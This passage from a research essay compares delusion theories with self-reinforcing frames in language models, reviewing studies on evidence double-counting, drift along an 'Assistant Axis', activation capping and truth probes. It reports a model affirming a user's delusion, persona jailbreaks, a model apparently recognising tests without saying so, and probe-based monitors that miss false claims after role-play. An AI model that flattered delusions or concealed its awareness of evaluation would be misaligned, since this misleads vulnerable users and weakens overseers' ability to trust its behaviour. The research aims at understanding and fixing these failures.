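| Incoming evidence | Sensation and other people's words | Text, including the model's own | Partial |
| Precision | The weight of a signal, which depends on the situation | The weight of a passage, which depends on its source | Close in effect |
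| Error signal | Computed all the time | Computed in training | Poor |
| Loop | Connections that run both ways between brain areas | Output that returns as context | Close in effect |
| Lasting storage | Memories, which recall may strengthen | None without notes, stored memory or later training | Poor |
| Contact with the world | Constant | Whatever users and tools supply | Poor for a chatbot, better for an agent |
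| What ends the state | Treatment, time, sometimes evidence | Deleting the text, strong evidence or a new frame | Poor |

Training gives a model its priors much as experience gives a person theirs. But a person can keep a belief long after forgetting the reasons for it. A model without notes stores its conclusions only in the transcript, so the evidence can affect every new reply as long as it is still in the context. An agent with notes is more like a person, because its notes can record a conclusion without the reasons for it.

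The incoming evidence differs mainly in how much of it the system made itself. Most of what reaches a person's senses comes from outside, but when two copies of a model talk to each other, the same weights generate everything after the opening prompt.

Precision has a rough counterpart that researchers can measure. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, recorded how strongly models favoured each possible answer to a problem, then showed them an answer proposed by a tool or a user. The results fitted a simple rule:

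final log-odds = w × earlier log-odds + push from the proposed answer.

A Bayesian reasoner has w = 1, because new evidence doesn't weaken old evidence. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. At w = 0.4, a model that had favoured one answer over another by 20 to 1 would favour it by only 3.3 to 1 before adding the push. Models also kept more of their earlier preference when a proposed number came from a user than when it came from a tool.

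This looks more like the weak priors in the standard account of how psychosis begins than like the strong priors that would protect a delusion. But w describes only behaviour, and a good fit to this rule doesn't show that a model estimates reliability.

### When a conclusion comes back as evidence

The comparison is strongest for the loop. In Jardri and colleagues' circular inference, a signal that one brain area sent to another comes back and is counted as new evidence. In self-conditioning, a sentence the model wrote becomes part of its context and can count as support for what the sentence asserts. In both cases, the system's own output returns through a channel that also carries outside information.

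The content of a message can't show where the message came from. Suppose you get two reports that a door is locked, and each report is right 80% of the time. With even odds beforehand, the door is 80% likely to be locked if the second report is a copy of the first, but 94% likely if the two are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can give the right answer in both cases. Any system that receives its own output as input therefore needs either a record of where signals came from or a way to cancel out its own.

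In the brain theory, inhibition does the cancelling. A chat model has a record of who wrote each turn, because markers in the text separate its own turns from the user's. Experiments are needed to test whether it uses this record properly.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to estimate probabilities from reports. They then repeatedly added a report that quoted the model's own latest estimate. The prompt made clear that these reports repeated old evidence, so the estimates should not have moved. After eight such reports, the estimates had moved up or down by about one unit of log-odds on average, which is enough to take an estimate from 50% to 73%.

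Extra training on sets of prompts that contained the same evidence reduced this drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence about as accurately as before. If they had been too sensitive to everything, reducing the drift should also have weakened their response to new evidence. The fault therefore seems to lie in how they used information about where a report came from.

The match with circular inference is only partial even here. A model's own sentence is real evidence about the document, so using it is double counting only when the model treats it as evidence about the world. The theory of circular inference in the brain has no such distinction, because sensory areas don't predict documents.

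### What the model's side lacks

A model's loop runs through text, which carries limited information. If a model gives Tuesday a probability of 70% and writes "The meeting is on Tuesday", the sentence doesn't show the other 30%. A loop between brain areas could return a graded signal instead. The software that runs a model usually keeps the activations from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but in ordinary use those activations depend only on the weights and the text. An experimenter can therefore copy the whole loop, edit one sentence and run it again, which nobody can do with a patient.

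The reconsolidation theory of delusions requires that recalling a claim strengthens the memory of it, which also can't happen in a model with fixed weights. But repeating a claim adds another copy of it to the context, which can have a similar effect until the conversation ends. The effect can last longer only through notes, a stored memory, a user who brings the claim back, or later training on the transcript.

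Without any of these, a fresh context removes the frame completely. This is probably the largest difference between the two cases. The clinical problem is that a person carries a delusion into every new conversation, including the one with a psychiatrist.

The remaining difference is how the state begins. In many theories, a delusion starts as an explanation for strange experiences that the person can't ignore. A chatbot has no stream of sensation between messages, so it has nothing to explain until somebody asks for an explanation. The difference is smaller for agents, because tool results keep arriving and may need explaining. They did for Claude Mythos 5, although the frame in that case came from the prompt and not from the results.

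### Is the model only playing a part?

A model that writes like a mystic may be playing a role, as an actor does. If so, it doesn't believe what it writes, so it can't have anything like a delusion.

However, a frame is an assumption that governs how a model treats new text, and a role can do that just as a belief can. It matters whether the model drops the role when something outside the role depends on it. An actor playing a deaf man still leaves the theatre when the fire alarm rings, but Mythos 5 did not stop more often when Anthropic added evidence that its environment was real.

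Asking a model what it believes can't settle the matter either. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models which correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it between 93% and 100% of the time when solving the problem. Because a model can reject an answer and still use it, researchers should measure a frame by what the model does with new information. The objection still counts against the word "delusion", which implies conviction, because nobody has shown that a model in a fixed frame has anything equivalent.

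### Does a model have prediction errors at all?

During training, software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This does not happen while a chatbot is talking. Critics can fairly say that "prediction" means different things in the two theories.

But a system can reach the same belief without computing an error. The update rule for the brain is equivalent to a weighted average:

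new belief = (prior precision × old belief + sensory precision × observation) / (prior precision + sensory precision).

This version contains no prediction error but always gives the same result, so a comparison of what the two systems conclude can still hold despite the objection.

A comparison of how delusions and self-reinforcing contexts develop has to account for prediction errors. In some theories, a delusion arises from errors the brain can't explain, or persists because the brain has learned to ignore them. These processes have no clear counterpart in a language model whose weights are fixed.

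### Similar results from different causes

Two systems can behave alike for unrelated reasons. Two colleagues who pass a rumour back and forth also count the same evidence twice, but this doesn't show that their exchange works by the same mechanism as a brain.

The office example also shows how the comparison can suggest predictions to test. If double counting is the problem, then breaking the loop should help in all three systems. For the colleagues, this means remembering who told whom. For a model, it means deleting its earlier words or discounting them correctly, and for a brain, in Jardri and colleagues' theory, it means stronger inhibition. Each prediction can fail separately, and success in one system is weak evidence about the others, so a result with a chatbot can suggest a psychiatry experiment, but researchers would still need to run it.

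### The trouble with psychiatric words

Words such as "delusion" can mislead people about both machines and patients. Someone who thinks a chatbot is deluded may spend an hour arguing with it when starting a new conversation would have been enough. Someone who has seen a chatbot recover that way may expect a patient to recover as easily, or conclude that people with delusions merely repeat themselves.

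In an ethics statement in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say that their results are not evidence that models suffer or have mental disorders, and that they don't intend to trivialise or stigmatise mental illness. The disclaimer helps readers who reach it, but most people see only the title. Neutral terms are safer. "Self-confirming frame" describes what a model does without suggesting a diagnosis, and lets "delusion" keep its ordinary clinical meaning.

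### Confident errors, linked symptoms and filled gaps

Three works compare models with psychiatric conditions directly, but each means something different from a frame that builds up in a context.

Xu and colleagues define a delusion as a wrong answer that the model gives with unusual confidence. In further experiments, they traced such answers to training data. They trained a model on questions about invented entities and found that it was confidently wrong about some of them even when the training answers contained no planted errors. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same answer. Removing the most similar examples and retraining the model reduced confident errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers.

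Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" removed ordinary errors more easily than confident ones. But confident errors fell by 65% to 72% when three models received 20 relevant passages before answering each trivia question. Confident errors therefore come from the weights, appear even in an empty context, and can often be corrected with evidence. By contrast, a frame built up by context should begin in the conversation, disappear when the conversation ends, and be able to override what the weights would otherwise produce.

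Lee and colleagues started from the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms cause one another. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt. In twelve open models, they looked for directions in the activations that corresponded to symptoms of depression and mania. They then asked each model the same 30 questions about these symptoms 50 times. When the model answered a question, its context included its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one, so it could not simply copy its earlier answer.

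For the first 25 rounds, the researchers steered the model towards one symptom, such as guilt. Related symptoms also increased, and many persisted for the 25 rounds after the steering stopped. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Since the weights were fixed and the steering had ended, only the text of the previous answers could carry the state from one round to the next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pattern can sustain itself through a model's own words. The model's weights link one symptom to another, but the loop also depends on the task, which feeds the model's answers back to it, so Lee and colleagues' description of the structure as lying inside the model is not quite accurate.

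Lee and colleagues also told the models to answer normally. This instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active than when only one was, even after they controlled for the strength of activation. They think this counts against the idea that models are just keeping their text coherent, because a text with one symptom should be more coherent than a text with several. But answers that express worthlessness, guilt and hopelessness fit together, and several of them may identify a depressed speaker more clearly than one does. The instruction could then have worked less well because the models were keeping that character coherent.

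This result resembles a self-confirming frame more than Xu and colleagues' confident errors do. But steering, rather than an ordinary conversation, started the state, and an instruction to behave normally is not evidence that a belief is false. Most of the symptoms concern mood and attitude, so the experiment doesn't test a false belief about the world.

*I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) is a theoretical comparison of people and models based on 75 papers, with no experiment of its own. Its central idea is that both fill gaps with predictions, as when someone sees a figure in a dark forest or a model invents a reference. Barros suggests that such errors are an inherent drawback of intelligence.

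A single filled gap is not a frame, because it doesn't have to affect the next answer. Two of Barros's observations come closer to describing a frame. A person with schizophrenia may mistake an inner voice for someone else's, and a model trained to predict from real text has to continue from its own output, so early mistakes can compound. Together, these observations suggest a system that loses track of what it produced itself. Barros's paper can't show whether people with schizophrenia or language models do this, but an experiment could.

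### One statement with three labels

The experiment would use a version of the beads task. The experimenter tells a model that someone has randomly picked one of two jars, one with mostly blue beads and the other with mostly green beads. An observer who is right 80% of the time reports, "The jar is mostly blue." The model should then assign a probability of 80%, or log-odds of 1.39, to the jar being mostly blue. It states its conclusion in the same words as the observer.

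The sentence "The jar is mostly blue" then appears once more with one of three labels. The label says that it is the model's own earlier answer, a repeat of the first report, or a report from a new observer who drew another bead. In a fourth condition, a row of crosses replaces the sentence. The experimenter then measures how much the model's log-odds have changed:

| Account | Crosses only | Own earlier answer | Repeated report | New independent report |
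|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Over-precise input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 1.39 |
| Circular inference | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | 1.39 or more |
| Deep attractor | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 1.39 |
| Attachment to one's own answer | 0 | Above 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

A deep attractor should strengthen the belief by itself, even when no statement appears, whereas circular inference should strengthen it only when something is fed back. The column for repeated reports distinguishes circular inference from simple attachment to one's own answers.

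A model might also continue its earlier text regardless of the labels. An experimenter can test for this by placing the labelled sentence sometimes in the model's turn and sometimes in the user's. If only the position affects the output, the model is probably following the pattern of the document.

After the measurement, the model would receive reports favoring the green jar until it returned to even odds. A correct reasoner needs one such report in the first three conditions and two after a new independent report. If a model needs six after seeing its own answer, seeing that answer has made its belief more resistant to evidence.

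People could play the same game. If circular inference explains delusions, those with more severe delusions should be more influenced by their own answers and by repeats. A negative result would not refute the theory, though, because a signal that echoes inside the brain may never carry a label that the person could use.

### What existing tests have found

The closest existing test is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was right for a city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others it saw crosses instead.

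Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With a visible answer and no advice, it never changed its answer. Showing the first answer also made Gemma overconfident, although it added no new information about the city.

The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Answers changed in 33.2% of trials when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is almost the reverse of correct reasoning, since another model's answer could be evidence, while seeing one's own answer again adds none. The result also fits circular inference poorly, because a system that had lost track of where the answer came from should have responded the same way under either label.

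Labels have had similar effects in other studies. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored identical selections about 0.4 points higher when the selections were labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument against an answer they had got right. On average, the models abandoned the correct answer 48.7% of the time when the argument was anonymous and 55.7% when it came with a note that they had written it in an earlier session. Attachment to the current answer can't explain the increase, since the argument opposed that answer. The models may give extra weight to anything labelled as theirs, or they may take the note as a hint that they had been wrong.

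In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, with all the probabilities needed to calculate the exact answer. When a source's three reports could only be copies, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna often gave too little weight to reports that agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, were almost exact. The other two models had reasoning switched off, so written reasoning may help prevent these errors.

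The results are more mixed when the reports are news stories. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models would accept lies about invented people. A note that three reports were reprints of one story made Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to accept the lies but had no clear effect on two small models. Without a note, Gemini accepted 76% of the lies after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent, and a model produces this kind of evidence when it restates its own claim in new words.

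So models' over-counting of repeats and favouring of their own answers seem to be separate faults, and strong models can avoid the first when the prompt gives them the probabilities. None of these experiments gave the same statement all three labels and then measured how much contrary evidence would overturn it.

A delusion should make contrary evidence count for less, but Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma overreacted to contrary advice, so we shouldn't assume that a model's earlier statements make it resist such evidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as a Bayesian reasoner would. When the answer was visible, the reaction was still twice as strong as it should have been, even after adjusting for the extra confidence Gemma gained from seeing it. But Gemma had stated its answer only once, so the labelled-statement experiment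 should also vary the number of earlier statements, for example from one to ten to fifty, to test whether this oversensitivity turns into resistance.

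## What interpretability shows about fixed frames

Two models can write the same sentence for different internal reasons, so experiments on output alone can't fully show why a model wrote it. Interpretability researchers study the model's activations instead. If a frame is a lasting internal state, they should be able to find it in the activations, push the model out of it and see whether the model returns. They have made good progress on finding such states but have hardly begun to test whether models return to them.

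### How to find a direction

At each layer of a model, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. To find a direction for flattery, they average the activations from flattering replies and from frank ones, then subtract the frank average from the flattering one. If each token had only two numbers, a flattering average of (4, 1) and a frank average of (2, 1) would give the direction (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The projection of a new activation measures how far it lies along that direction. For (3.5, 6) the projection is 3.5, which is closer to the flattering average's projection of 4 than to the frank average's projection of 2.

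Directions for character traits are called persona vectors. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's group also used the vectors to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector from a description of the trait alone. Developers can then monitor the trait or suppress it without retraining the model.

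The conclusions an experimenter can draw about a direction depend on how they test it. If a classifier can read a property from the activations, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The wide angle that Simhi and colleagues found between refusing and complying therefore could not explain why refusals persist. Adding the direction to the activations tests whether it can affect behaviour. Because a large push in almost any direction will change something, the experimenter should also try random directions of the same length. Removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it.

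### The assistant among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in models' activations that separates the trained assistant character from the other characters a model can play. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded answers that were not in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest. They also collected answers from each model in its default assistant character.

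The roles differed most along a single direction, with reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92), and the ordinary assistant was very near one end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary assistant's average activation minus the average for all the fully played roles.

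Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that built it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma switch to mystical, poetic prose.

That result suggests a possible explanation for why copies of Claude ended up writing about cosmic unity. The association may even predate assistant training. Lu and colleagues also steered base models, which have only learned to predict text, and steering them towards the assistant made them mention spiritual or religious purposes less often. But none of these models is Claude, and strong steering may produce a different style from the one a conversation drifts into. Testing the explanation would require measuring Claude's position along the axis during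 self-play.

### Therapy, philosophy and code

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis. They had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models tested, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

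In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged at first. Its projection on the axis fell as the user kept insisting that there was more to it than pattern matching. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and its projection stayed low.

The user was also getting more extreme, which could explain why the model looks stuck. Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well the latest user message predicts the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R-squared of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

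Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change in position, which is evidence against lock-in. A sluggish model would show the opposite pattern. If each reply moved only a tenth of the way from the previous position to the one the latest message called for, and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain 19% of the variation in position and 95% of the variation in its change.

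They caution, however, that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. People who ask about code tend to keep asking about code, and a distressed user usually stays distressed for a while. If the positions that successive messages call for correlate at 0.95, and the measurements contain a little noise, the same sluggish model would give about 70% for position and 9% for change, which is very close to the real figures. A user may also repeat the model's claims back to it, in which case self-conditioning would work through the user's messages.

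A cleaner test would send the same message after different histories. For example, an experimenter could ask for a packing list after 15 turns of philosophy and after 15 turns of coding. If the model's internal state is the same both times, the history has no effect on it, and any difference measures that effect directly.

Another of Lu and colleagues' conversations comes close to this. They told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, which put it far from the assistant end. Questions about the character's background pushed it further away. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back, and enough of them returned it to its usual range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

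So ordinary questions can partly restore the assistant character while the whole history is still in the context, though this took several questions. In a separate test with no role to play, the three models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful questions. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor", but the practical questions caused some of the return to the assistant character, so this is not yet evidence of an attractor in the strict sense.

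### A floor under the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by changing the activations directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection on the Assistant Axis:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on the axis, and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the difference is −3, and the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3 units along the axis, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Bigelow and colleagues found that ordinary steering, which adds the same amount every time, acts like a change of prior. Capping changes the activation only when the projection is below the floor, which means the model has moved too far from the assistant.

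The researchers set the floor close to the assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell the model to play a character who would answer a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had worked between 65% and 89% of the time, so after a cut of that size the models would still give harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the requests.

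They also replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping and the same user messages. With capping, Qwen hedged about its own awareness and did not reinforce the delusion. This shows that the axis affects the behaviour, but it does not show how the drift sustained itself. The capped model wrote different replies, which became part of its context, so its later answers could have improved because of the capping or because of the better transcript. Removing the capping halfway through would help separate these two explanations.

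Distance from the assistant is only moderately correlated with harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen each of the 275 roles, let it answer one harmless question and then asked it a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the assistant, the more often it answered the second question harmfully (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

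The axis also covers only one part of a frame, the assumption about who is speaking. Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation while working through its task much as an assistant would, so capping would probably not have corrected that belief.

### Inference or copying?

A model could stay in a frame because it has inferred what kind of situation it is in, or because it copies patterns from earlier in the text. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fit well, but that could not distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because rewording the earlier turns should weaken a frame that depends on copying and leave an inferred one mostly intact.

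Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, studied the question with a much simpler kind of context. They assigned 16 unrelated nouns to positions on a four-by-four grid or around a ring, then generated text by walking randomly between neighbouring words. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word in the walk. A model that only copies could do this with induction heads alone, while a model that infers structure would represent the whole layout.

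When the text mixed walks from the grid and the ring in equal parts, the activations contained both layouts at once, in separate sets of dimensions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. Llama also needed more text to learn the grid, which has 24 links, than the ring, which has 16, as one would expect if it favoured simpler structures.

That last finding is weak evidence, because in walks of equal length each step on the ring recurs one and a half times as often as each step on the grid. A copier that needs several repetitions could therefore also learn the ring sooner. The paper's numerical measure of how well the activations match the layout doesn't help much. It rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones, with a margin of 0.076, and lower values mean a better match.

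The researchers then took the activation at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it into a ring walk that ended with the same word. In the late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours, including neighbours that never followed that word in the ring walk. The researchers take this as a sign that more than copying is involved, but the result is also compatible with copying alone, because the model could have copied those neighbours from the grid walk, where the activation came from.

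Steering gives better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations, calculated from other walks, moved predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid. Random directions of the same length and a direction calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Predictions about links that the context had not shown were much harder to steer. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together, which seems right for this task. We don't know whether this is also true of a frame in a conversation, because a walk among nouns has no speaker and no claims to believe.

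### When "true" and "false" change places

Researchers have also looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of building a lie detector. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, paired each question with both answers, and trained a classifier to tell from the activations which answer was true.

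Lampinen and colleagues began by giving the model a prompt which said that it was opposite day and included a few examples of reversed answers. The classifier then scored true answers as false and false ones as true. It had apparently learned something like "the answer that I am supposed to give", which is normally the true one. They therefore retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both.

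The improved direction still flipped during longer conversations. In one, the model talked about its own consciousness. In another, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions stayed about the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Gemma's accuracy changed in the same way, falling from 78% to zero on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra case is clearer because it is debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are true.

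The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them. The scores changed in much the same way when Gemma itself held the conversation about consciousness. They barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. Playing a part seems to have a larger effect than reading about one, although the stories also differed from the conversations in subject and wording.

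In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. A fixed belief should not reverse with every change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is playing a role rather than changing its mind in any deeper sense. Their result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most.

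A truth classifier, or probe, can stop tracking truth inside a role-play. In ordinary question answering, the true answer is also the one the assistant should give and the one that fits the text so far, so we can't tell which of these a probe trained there has learned. In a role-play, they can differ. Suppose a monitor flags every claim that scores below zero, and "crystals can cure infections" scores −3 in an empty context. After twenty turns in which the model has played a spiritual healer, the same claim might score +2, and the monitor would miss it in the conversation where it could do the most harm.

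Testing the probe on general facts might not reveal the problem, because those facts kept their scores in these conversations. The test would also need questions about the topic of the conversation itself. Steering a model along such directions carries a similar risk. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The experiments measured the flipped direction after the false answers were in the text, so they do not show that the direction causes those answers. They also used only a few conversations. The flip was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be more prone to the flip.

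### Does a model represent text as its own?

In ordinary chats, turn markers show a model which words are its own, but the style of the text might show this too.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They then trained a classifier on each model's activations as it read its own summaries and human ones. Even without the article, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored a random summary by the model higher than a random human one about 99% of the time. Without the article, how predictable the text was to the model did not help distinguish the two, so the signal is more than familiarity. But because the comparison was only with human writing, the classifier may have detected that a machine wrote the summary, rather than which machine.

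Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a model uses such information. They found a direction that could make Llama 3 8B claim or deny that it had written a text. When they removed it, the model's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text, so the model relies on this direction when asked about authorship. However, the direction responds most to text in the typical style of a trained chatbot, so it may represent "sounds like an assistant" more than "mine". If so, it would respond as strongly to a partner's messages in self-play as to the model's own.

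*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that whether a model treats a word as its own also depends on what came before the word. The researchers placed an unrelated word in Claude Opus 4.1's turn and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if they added the word's concept to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to say it had meant to write it. Adding the concept afterwards did not have this effect.

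A long conversation might have the same effect as the researchers' intervention. Once the context is full of mysticism, a planted mystical sentence fits the earlier activations, and the model may respond as if it had written the sentence itself. An experimenter could test this by planting the same sentence at turn 2 and at turn 50 and comparing how often the model's replies disown it.

### Turning activations into text

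All of these directions test for something researchers already had in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

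Describing a model's activations could be very useful for studying frames because it leaves the context unchanged, whereas asking the model about its situation, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, changes it. But the training does not reward truth, so a description can be fluent and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic has moved its interpretability work towards uses of this kind. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

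### Pushing a model out of a frame

The most direct test of lock-in would be to let a conversation settle far from the assistant end of the axis, push the activations back toward that end for a few turns, and then stop. A second run would use the same user messages without the push, and the experimenter would compare where the two runs end.

The push changes both the model's replies and the saved activations from earlier tokens. To test for an attractor, the experimenter should delete the saved activations but keep the replies that the model wrote during the push. If the model then returned to the frame, that would mean the older part of the conversation outweighs the newer replies. Restoring the original replies as well would make the test uninformative, because the model's input would be identical to that of the undisturbed run and it would "return" whether or not there is an attractor.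 Lengthening the push from one turn to between three and ten would show how wide the basin is. The experimenter should also put the same replies into a conversation that never drifted, to check that the user's messages alone don't produce the frame.

Another test would hide the model's own earlier replies from it. With an open model, the experimenter can do this without shortening the context by blocking attention, the mechanism through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. The user's later messages must also be blocked from attending to the replies, because they would otherwise pass on information from them. Blocking attention to a similar amount of the user's text in another run would control for the loss of information. If Qwen stopped affirming the user's delusion only when its own replies were hidden, self-conditioning would be the likely cause of the affirmations.

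The last comparison is between a frame that somebody asserts and one that the model has acted on. Suppose the frame is a secret code in the city's bus timetables. In one context, the user states that the code exists and gives the details. In another, the model's earlier replies help to decode it. A third contains the same replies under the name of a different assistant. All three should be equally long and make the same claims, a control that Lampinen and colleagues' stories lacked. The experimenter would measure the truth score for questions about the code, then count how many contrary facts must be added before the model stops treating the code as real.

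| Test | The latest message sets the frame | The model's own replies sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| Push for a few turns, then stop | Both runs match as soon as the push ends | The runs stay apart for a while, and longer after a longer push |
| Hide the model's earlier replies | Little change | The model moves back towards the assistant |
| Assert the frame or act on it | Similar resistance to contrary facts | More resistance after acting on it |

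The third context, with the replies under another name, would show whether authorship matters. If those replies produce as much resistance as the model's own, their content is enough to produce it.

These experiments should include models that reason before they answer. Lu and colleagues tested no such models, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes, so turning it on may also keep a model from staying in a fixed frame.
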